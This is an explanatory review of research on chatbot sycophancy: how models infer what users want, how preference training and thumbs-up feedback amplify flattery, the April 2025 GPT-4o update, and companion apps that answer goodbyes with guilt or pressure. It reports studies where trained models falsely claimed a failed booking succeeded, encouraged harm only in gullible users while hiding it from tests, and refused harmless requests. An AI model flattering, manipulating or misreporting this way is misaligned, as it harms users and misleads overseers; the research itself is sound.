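Their own method uses natural conversations to try to isolate what the model infers about the user, whether or not it is correct. The model is given a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about 13 of the user's traits, including how much the user trusts AI. The researchers compress the model's activity h at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, v = Ah. They then add Bv to the activity of a second copy of the model, which is given the questions but not the conversation, and adjust A and B through training until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. Anything the second copy can report about that particular user must therefore come from v.

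To change an inference, the researchers add the difference between the average v for two kinds of user. On Llama, this switched the answer about the trait in 78% of tests, compared with 21% when they steered the ordinary activity and 13% when they steered in a random direction. The comparison favours their method, because training optimised it for these questions. The method is also imprecise, since it changed answers about the other twelve traits 37% of the time. Holmov and colleagues also report that changing the user's inferred intent affected whether models refused the same harmful request.

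A chatbot might infer much about a user that a fixed list of traits would miss. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), a project of the research group Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues instead trained language models, called decoders, to describe the user from another model's internal activity. One of their concerns is that a chatbot could infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. They report that the decoder outperforms asking the model directly, works in new contexts, and predicts how the model's behaviour changes when researchers edit its activity. If so, a chatbot's own account of its user leaves out some of what it has inferred.

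### Asking models what users want

The simplest method is still to ask the model directly. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* to study what models assume users are looking for. The researchers suspected that chatbots flatter users because they wrongly assume that people want reassurance more than information.

Researchers asked models about their users in two ways. In the open-ended version, the model describes its "top three possible mental models" of the user and gives each a probability before replying to the message. When someone wrote that a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding, Llama 70B's first suggestion was "Hurt and Seeking Validation", at 0.5. In the structured version, the model scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine measures. Five concern the kind of support the user wants, such as emotional support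 or information. The other four are whether the user wants validation, wants objectivity, is right, and knows more about the situation than the model does.

The researchers used three sets of personal messages: requests for advice, accounts of conflicts with other people, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose forum posts whose writers were in the wrong. For comparison, they used trivia questions, questions based on false beliefs about cancer, and ordinary chats.

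"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended answers about personal messages. It appeared in 12% to 16% of them, depending on the set of messages. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini's. The word "validation" appeared in about 26% of answers about personal messages and 2% of those about ordinary chats. Most answers didn't use the word, but these counts leave out phrases such as "seeking reassurance", so they understate how often the models assumed that people were seeking validation.

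The structured scores show that the models did not assume people wanted comfort *instead of* information.

| Messages | Wants validation | Wants emotional support | Wants information or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Requests for advice | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Conflicts with other people | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary chats | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Trivia questions | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

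The models score the wish for information high in all kinds of messages. In personal messages, they also assume the person wants comfort, which is often reasonable. When people judged a sample of the messages on the same nine points, the largest models agreed with them moderately well. Given one message that people had scored high on a point and one they had scored low, a model ranked the two correctly about 72% of the time.

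### From the assumption to the reply

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether these assumptions correlate with flattering replies. They had a language model rate each reply from 1 to 5 on how much it validates the user's emotions, how indirect it is, and how far it accepts the user's framing. The higher a model scored the user's need for emotional support, the more validating its reply tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.62. Replies also tended to accept the user's framing more when the model assumed that the user was right, with a correlation of 0.47.

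Distress could produce the first correlation by itself, because a message from an upset user is likely to get both a high score for emotional need and a sympathetic reply. Asking a model what it assumes about the user can also change the result, since models were sometimes more sycophantic after stating their assumptions.

Steering avoids these problems because the message stays the same. The researchers trained probes to predict the structured scores from the activity of two Llama models, averaged over the user's message. For the larger model, the probes accounted for 64% of the variation in the scores on average, and 91% for emotional support. As the model wrote its reply, the researchers steered it by adding αv to its activity, where v is the probe's direction and α ranged from −4 to 4.

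| What the push makes the model assume | Emotional validation | Indirectness | Accepting the user's framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants comfort, company or validation, is right, or knows more | rises | rises | no consistent change |
| The user wants information or practical help | falls | no reliable change | falls slightly |
| The user wants objectivity | no reliable change | rises | no consistent change |

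A model steered to assume the user wanted objectivity hedged more, whereas Cheng and colleagues had predicted that it would flatter less. They suggest this is because less objective replies are more opinionated and so more direct. This seems plausible, since someone trying to be objective about Nadia's quarrel might well avoid saying who was wrong.

Most of the trends in the first two rows were very consistent, with rank correlations above 0.89 between the strength of the push and the amount of validation for almost all the comfort-related probes. But a rank correlation measures how steadily the replies change, not how much. The validation rating also counts ordinary sympathy, such as "I am sorry to hear this". A reply that comforted Nadia and then told her to apologise to Tom would score high on validation, even though it would be good advice. Accepting a mistaken framing is closer to what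 critics worry about, and steering changed it only a little.

Steering had weaker and noisier effects on factual sycophancy, such as agreeing that Laura Bush owned a dog that belonged to another First Lady. Pushing towards objectivity made this kind of agreement more common. Cheng and colleagues suggest that changing a model's assumptions about a user can't supply facts it doesn't know. Another possible reason is that some models represent different kinds of sycophancy separately. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the steering directions for the two were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means identical). In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that Cheng and colleagues steered, the similarity was −0.11, so the directions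 were almost unrelated.

### Whether these are beliefs about the user

Cheng and colleagues use "assumptions" as shorthand and don't claim to have found beliefs. They acknowledge that their directions may capture features of language that correlate with the assumptions, or that something else they haven't identified may drive the replies.

Two of their results make this a serious possibility. Probes on Llama 70B's activity predicted GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for a user almost as well as Llama's own. A probe that predicts other companies' models this well may be reading how emotional the message sounds, which any capable model would notice, rather than a conclusion particular to Llama. Steering also didn't always change what the model said about the user: its stated assumptions moved in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes on the larger model and only 15 of 36 on the smaller one.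 If steering worked by changing an assumption, we would expect the model to report the change more often.

Other evidence suggests that the probes do track inferences about the user. When the researchers added either "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or the opposite instruction to the same message, the probe scores moved as expected. The same was true of 61 of their 63 probes, each tested with its own pair of instructions. But the instructions mention support, so a probe that detects emotional language might respond to them too. The steering results are the closest test so far of whether a chatbot's inferences about the user affect how much it flatters. They suggest that these inferences do have an effect, but the results could also reflect a response to emotional language.

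### Why models might expect people to want reassurance

Cheng and colleagues think models have learned this expectation from conversations between people, who often want comfort when they ask a friend "I didn't mess that up, did I?" People may want something different when they ask a chatbot the same question.

To test this, the researchers wrote 48 pairs of questions with GPT-4o's help. In each pair, one question implicitly asks for reassurance and the other asks for information about the same situation. One group of annotators judged what kind of support the asker wanted, and another imagined putting the question to an AI. For the questions worded to seek reassurance, the first group chose emotional support or reassurance 94% of the time and the second group 58%. On 50 of the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. Models gave both sets average validation-seeking scores above 0.72.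 Cheng and colleagues see this as following the human pattern.

The two groups answered different questions, which weakens the comparison. The first was asked what "the asker" was "primarily seeking", and the second what they themselves would "primarily expect" from an AI. Someone might want comfort from a chatbot but not expect to get it. Cheng and colleagues partly address this with another experiment, in which annotators judged what the writer of a text wanted. The researchers described the text either as a message or as a message to an AI. Annotators again thought that writers wanted more information and practical help from an AI, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

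Even at the 58% figure, people expected some form of reassurance from the AI more often than not when a question was worded to seek it, so a chatbot that makes the same assumption will often be right. The researchers didn't test whether the models' expectation comes from human conversation in the training text. Preference training may also contribute by rewarding agreeable replies.

### Conversations that ended in delusion

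Cheng and colleagues also applied the structured questions to eight real transcripts from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm in "delusional spirals", long exchanges in which a chatbot reinforced false beliefs. Each transcript had more than 500 turns. All three models that read them gave higher scores to assumptions linked with sycophancy, especially that the user wanted emotional support, companionship and belonging, than to assumptions that the user wanted information, practical help or objectivity. With GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores for the sycophancy-linked assumptions rose as the conversations went on. With Llama 70B, both sets of scores fell. The researchers think this may be because Llama handles long texts less well.

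The scores may have risen because these people wanted more companionship from the chatbot as they became more attached to it. They don't show that an assumption caused the harm, and without similar transcripts from people who came to no harm, it's unclear whether the pattern is unusual. In 180 simulated conversations with a suggestible user, the assumed wish for emotional support, companionship and belonging rose again with all three models. The assumed wish for validation fell with Gemini and Llama and followed no clear pattern with GPT-4o, so "seeking validation" may be the wrong description of what builds up over a long conversation.

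### A suspicious model that flatters less

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, found a model that was more inclined to assume users want validation but flattered them less, which suggests that the assumption alone is not enough to produce flattery. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. The sets of documents described the same tasks but gave users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them.

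The researchers then gave the copies 300 requests for advice and asked them the same questions about the user that Cheng and colleagues had asked. Compared with the others, the copy trained on exploitative users assumed that users were seeking more validation and less objectivity, yet its replies scored lowest on validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. Its descriptions of users help to explain the low scores, since 36% of them mentioned manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage, compared with 8% or less for the other models. One user didn't feel like helping her husband negotiate a cheaper car repair after doing a lot for him that year. The original model described her as unappreciated and looking for balance, while the copy trained on exploitative users said she was using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage".

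This finding is consistent with the steering results, because steering changes one direction at a time, while the training changed many things together. The training also raised the copy's scores on dark personality traits, so the copy may have become colder towards everyone. The finding does mean that the validation-seeking score alone can't predict flattery. A model may comfort someone it takes to be hurt and resist someone it takes to be manipulative, even if it infers that both want approval.

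The same copy attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models, and was less willing to help with them. Yet it was more willing than the original model to help with malicious requests. A developer who tried to reduce flattery by giving a model a lower opinion of its users could create a worse problem.

### Dashboards and steering as remedies

To help Nadia, a dashboard would have to display something like "wants reassurance: 80%" and let her lower it. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing this kind of display. Participants in the TalkTuner study wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7) and to control it (6.0). However, five were uncomfortable seeing a machine's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. Most participants were students or researchers, and their tasks gave them little reason to prefer a flattering answer.

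If Nadia hopes to hear that Tom is at fault, she may leave the reassurance setting where it is or turn it up. The dashboard would still show her that the chatbot's sympathy might depend on what it infers she wants, which could make her trust the chatbot's verdict less. But the dashboard can only be as good as its probes. For a closed model, only the developer has the access needed to build one, and the developer may profit from the flattery.

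Developers could also use steering, which requires nothing from users. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, steering the model's assumptions about the user lowered an automatic rating of reply quality by about 10% at most, while steering directly against sycophancy lowered it by more than 50% in the worst case. They warn against shifting a model in the same direction for everyone. A frightened patient and a person defending a cruel remark may both want reassurance, but only the person defending the remark needs to hear less of it.

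Finding a good direction for steering is also difficult. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested several ways of computing directions on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the best for detecting a behaviour was often not the best for changing it. Similarly, the second set of TalkTuner probes read traits slightly less accurately but steered better. When Bajwa and Poesio steered the model towards sycophancy, one direction raised its sycophancy rating from about 1 to more than 9 out of 10, but its coherence rating was then only about 3 or 4, compared with above 9 at half that strength. They tested only whether steering could produce sycophancy in replies that lacked it, not how well it removes sycophancy. Baez and colleagues did reduce sycophancy in Llama. With one combined direction, the lowest rates of giving in were 11% on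 facts and 14% on opinions, and with a separate direction for each they were 9% and 7%.

Users can also reword their questions. Models gave the 48 reassurance-seeking questions an average validation-seeking score of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for the information-seeking versions of the same situations. Instead of asking whether she was wrong, Nadia could ask how Tom might see the evening and what she could do to put things right. Cheng and colleagues didn't report whether this wording gets better advice, and Nadia would have to doubt the first answer before she thought to try it.

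## Whether training rewards comfort and engagement

A chatbot that infers that Nadia wants reassurance won't necessarily give it to her. The usual explanation for why chatbots do is preference training, which works in three steps:

1. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score.
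3. The developer trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

If people tend to prefer agreeable replies in the first step, the reward model learns to score those replies higher, and the chatbot learns to write more of them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) set out this explanation in full and tested each step in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

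### How a slight preference grows

The researchers first took 15,000 comparisons that people had made between chatbot replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model then predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. But people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

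Training can magnify this slight lean, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A common kind of reward model gives each reply a score, r, and assumes that a rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If 60% of raters prefer a comforting reply to a candid one, the comforting reply scores ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher. In the ideal case, training then makes the probability of each reply proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

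Suppose a model comforts people like Nadia 30% of the time before preference training, and every comforting reply has the same 0.41 advantage over every candid one. After training, it will comfort them 39% of the time if β = 1 and 76% of the time if β = 5, which is more often than the raters preferred comforting replies.

The same mathematics shows when this won't happen. If the model almost never agrees with a false claim to begin with, training has little to amplify. If corrections score higher than agreement, training reduces sycophancy. However, scoring higher on average isn't enough, because under strong training a few flattering replies with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found in their experiments that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that this shifted the chatbot's behaviour in every set-up they tried.

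Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the bare corrections gave no explanation and the researchers had picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters showed a similar pattern, but they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so convincing falsehoods had misled them rather than flattery.

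The results for the third step were mixed. Training Claude 2 with this reward model made it more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that users said they liked. But when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of several replies from an older model, the chosen replies repeated fewer mistakes. When they added a request for truthful answers before the conversation, the same reward model chose less sycophantic replies, which suggests it could distinguish truthful replies from flattering ones better than its ordinary scores indicated.

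### What comes before preference training

Some sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's preference training began, and later work has traced part of it to pretraining. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base models to released chatbots. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence shifted the log-odds between B and the model's own answer. This separates the effect of the claim from the model's initial confidence in its answer.

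Every base model shifted its answers toward the option someone claimed was correct, and the size of the shift depended on who made the claim. For example, a professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. The researchers made ten such comparisons for each model family on each of four question sets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same source had the larger effect in both the base model and the released chatbot. But much of the shift was not due to deference, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

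Giving in to an objection has a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every chatbot gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally confident in them. This difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Each later stage increased the tendency to give in in OLMo 2, but preference training reduced it in Tülu 3, a family built on Llama 3.1.

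So preference training isn't the only cause of sycophancy about facts, and its effect depends on how developers do it. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible. Their multiple-choice exam questions also don't involve anyone's hurt or guilt, which matter most in Nadia's case.

### Training on users' own ratings

Paid raters usually judge conversations that other people had, so a chatbot trained on their choices can learn only what works on raters in general. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating replies to their own messages, which contain information about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot could learn from this kind of feedback.

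The researchers started with Llama 3 8B after its ordinary safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained the model on those labels. They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What tends to earn a thumbs-up | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Supporting something harmful that the user wants to do | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
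| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking went through, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

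At first every simulated user rewarded these replies, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The gameable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

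Selective behaviour like this is much better evidence that the model uses a user model than flattery of everyone would be. Reassuring everyone can win approval without a user model, but encouraging harm in every conversation would have pleased only 2% of these users and put off the rest. To win the approval of the 2% without putting off the others, the model had to tell users apart and answer them differently. The trained model also gave different replies when the researchers presented it with two almost identical users who differed only in character.

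The model's inference may have been simple. It had a written description of each user, and Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, in which a particular cue in the text triggers behaviour that is otherwise hidden. They report that the result holds even if the description doesn't mention gullibility, so the model wasn't just reacting to that one word. A larger limitation is that no real people took part, so the experiment shows what training can do if a few users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them.

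### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the models scored better on safety tests, so a developer could easily have thought the problem was solved.

They also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was reliably best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

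Standard tests missed most of the damage. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on existing measures of sycophancy and toxic language, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were gameable. Those tests use general prompts, while the models misbehaved only with a particular kind of user. A test for selective flattery therefore has to vary the user as well as the question.

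Asking the model to write out its reasoning didn't help much either. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even though the training hadn't included any written reasoning. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and caution that what the model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that study came out, OpenAI had trouble with the same kind of feedback. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

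OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

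OpenAI's tests were poorly suited to catching this. The model did well on automated tests, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. If users reward flattery, a trial that measures whether they like the model will favour the flattering version, so the trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal.

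This episode is the best real-world evidence that user approval can push a chatbot towards flattery, but it comes from OpenAI's own early assessment. The company didn't report what happened when it removed only the thumbs-up signal, and outsiders can't run that test. It also didn't say that the chatbot flattered some users more than others. The episode therefore supports the claim about incentives but doesn't show that a model of the user was involved.

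Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, treat personality problems in a model as a reason to delay its launch, and let some users try new versions earlier. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users notice the consequences of bad advice, but it may not help Nadia, who could stay satisfied for years if she never learns how much she hurt Tom.

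### Memory and personal context

OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Two academic studies suggest that the effect may be fairly general.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and compared how models answered with and without this context. Models tended to agree with users more when they had it, and the largest increases came with memory profiles, summaries of what a system has learned about a user. The context also made replies reflect a user's point of view more, but only when the model could accurately infer that point of view from it. A general habit of agreeing wouldn't depend on accurate inference, so this result, like the one from simulated therapy, suggests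 that the models were using a model of the user. Unlike the therapy result, it has the advantage of coming from real people's conversations.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) used invented conversations in which a user reveals a misconception, then tested whether five models repeated it later. Models with any of three memory systems were more sycophantic than models that reread the old chat. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the conversation, possibly because a short note such as "believes that vitamin C cures colds" keeps the user's claim but drops the chatbot's correction. A system that kept both might avoid some of the problem.

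### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which gives their makers an incentive to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation.

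Researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two people checked whether the app's reply used guilt, curiosity or pressure to prolong the chat.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
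| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

On average, the first five apps answered 37.4% of goodbyes with a tactic to keep the user from leaving. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint. In three sets of real conversations, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye, though people who had chatted for longer were more likely to say one.

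The researchers tested the tactics by having 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

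Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every tactic. They didn't stay out of enjoyment. In a sample of those who replied, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of manipulation itself, because "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer, while most of the other messages invite one. An ordinary friendly question at the end would have made a better comparison.

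In a final experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. Tactics that prolong a conversation may therefore lose the company customers.

These apps don't seem to need theory of mind to do this. Each conversation started afresh and lasted only four exchanges before the goodbye, so the chatbot had little information about the user beyond their wish to leave. The same few tactics could work on almost anyone. An app that stored months of conversations with a user could choose a more personal tactic, but this study didn't test that.

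Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, examined companion apps in its 2026 report *Artificial Intimacy*. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), part of a series on that report, cites separate Ofcom research in which 81% of UK children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the past six months. The article also describes how the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, tested ten AI systems' responses to hateful views. About one in thirty replies from mainstream systems was high-risk. Companions did worse than general assistants, and the risk grew as conversations went on. If longer conversations are riskier, designs that prolong them could do harm even when no single reply is very manipulative.

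### What companies intend

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms "actively exploit" goodbyes. Their evidence shows how the apps respond to goodbyes and that the companies could profit from those responses, but not that anyone chose them. Many of the chatbots play characters that users created, and a clingy character may beg people to stay because clingy characters in fiction do. Training for longer conversations could also produce the behaviour without anyone setting it as a goal.

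The researchers attribute the result for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, to the app's different purpose. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and the other apps' rates don't closely match their business models. Chai, which shows advertisements, had the lowest rate of the five, well below that of Replika, which had no advertisements at the time.

Replika advertises a "companion who cares", while OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. OpenAI also says it looks at thumbs-up clicks and usage patterns when it tests new versions on users. A company needs to know whether people find its product useful, and it can measure use without training the model to increase it. But if flattery improves these measurements, users can end up with a flattering model despite the company's good intentions, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

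### Changing the reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that developers subtract a penalty during training from the score of replies that agree with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops preference training from making sycophancy worse, so that the chatbot otherwise stays as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty leaves in place any sycophancy the model had before preference training. It also suits factual errors better than quarrels, because someone has to decide when the user is wrong, which is the difficult part in Nadia and Tom's case.

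Another approach changes what the model's preferences depend on. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire distinguish between what a model represents and what it relies on. For example, a reward model may represent that a reply agrees with the user, but shouldn't prefer the reply for that reason. The researchers find a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the unwanted concept, and during preference training they penalise the model when changes along that direction affect which reply it prefers.

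This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data or harming general abilities. The sycophancy came from a laboratory set-up in which it emerges from the data as a whole rather than from any single example, so results may differ for ordinary flattery. The approach still suits the problem well, since a developer would want the chatbot to notice that Nadia wants comfort without letting that determine who it says was at fault.

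### Rules on manipulation and dependence

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness and gullibility aren't on that list, although the model in the simulated therapy experiment learned to target users with similar traits. A goodbye message that delays an adult by a minute or so probably wouldn't cause significant harm. Months of growing dependence might count as significant harm, but someone would have to show that the chatbot's techniques caused it.

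California's companion chatbot law, passed in 2025, deals more with confusion and crises. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if they might mistake it for a person, have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind children at least every three hours to take a break.

According to a 2025 commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School, existing rules miss the main risk, which is design that makes users believe a chatbot cares about them. The UK's Online Safety Act, according to the commentary, covers companion chatbots when they let people share content, but concentrates on removing harmful content and protecting children. This criticism applies to the goodbye messages, since a moderator would find nothing to remove in "You're leaving already?", which is manipulative only because of its timing and purpose.

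## How much this changes what people believe and do

A flattering reply harms Nadia only if it affects her, for example by making her surer that Tom is at fault or stopping her from ringing him. Experiments show that chatbots can change people's beliefs and some of their choices. But few of these experiments show whether a chatbot does this by working out what a particular person thinks or wants, because most compare chatbots that differ in some other way.

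### One conversation about a quarrel

The best-known experiments on comfort are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers gave 2,405 people in the United States either a sycophantic reply, which endorsed the user's actions, or a reply that disapproved of them.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a quarrel, then read a prepared reply. Forum readers had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but the participants didn't know that. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the sycophantic version raised or lowered average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale.

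| Experiment | People | "I was in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared replies in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Prepared replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, participants' intention to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to make things better or changing their own behaviour fell by about 10%, though the average stayed above the middle of the scale. These ratings measure intentions, and nobody checked whether people apologised in real life. But participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

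People also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted their source more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A warm tone didn't change how people judged the quarrel. They trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

The comparison chatbot was harsher than a good adviser would be. The researchers told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Perhaps the sycophantic chatbot left people as sure of themselves as they already were, and the other one made them doubt. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement. But their sycophantic chatbot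 endorsed users about as often as commercial ones do, so the results are still a reasonable guide to what might change if ordinary chatbots became much more critical.

The prepared replies also show that flattery can work without any model of the user. Everyone assigned the same version of a quarrel read the same text, so it could not have been tailored to the individual reader. The effects were larger with the prepared replies than in the live chat, though that may be because people hold firmer views about their own conflicts than about a stranger's.

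In a widely quoted result, the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had blamed the writer. But according to the 2025 version of the paper, the models had to give a verdict of at most two tokens. A chatbot writing a full reply might side with the writer more or less often.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user's plan was questionable, so that agreeing with it would have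 a downside.

The effects were small. People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, and the sycophantic chatbot narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-life social contact was 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The satisfaction result is less certain because the researchers preregistered it only as an exploratory measure.

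Several feared effects did not appear. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and didn't differ reliably in intellectual humility, in how understood they felt by others, or in how they rated themselves against the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. This suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things.

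Even so, when another 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice. In the three-week study, participants also felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as time went on, even though the researchers wiped its memory after every conversation, so feeling understood is poor evidence that a chatbot has built up a detailed picture of someone.

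### Heavy use and dependence

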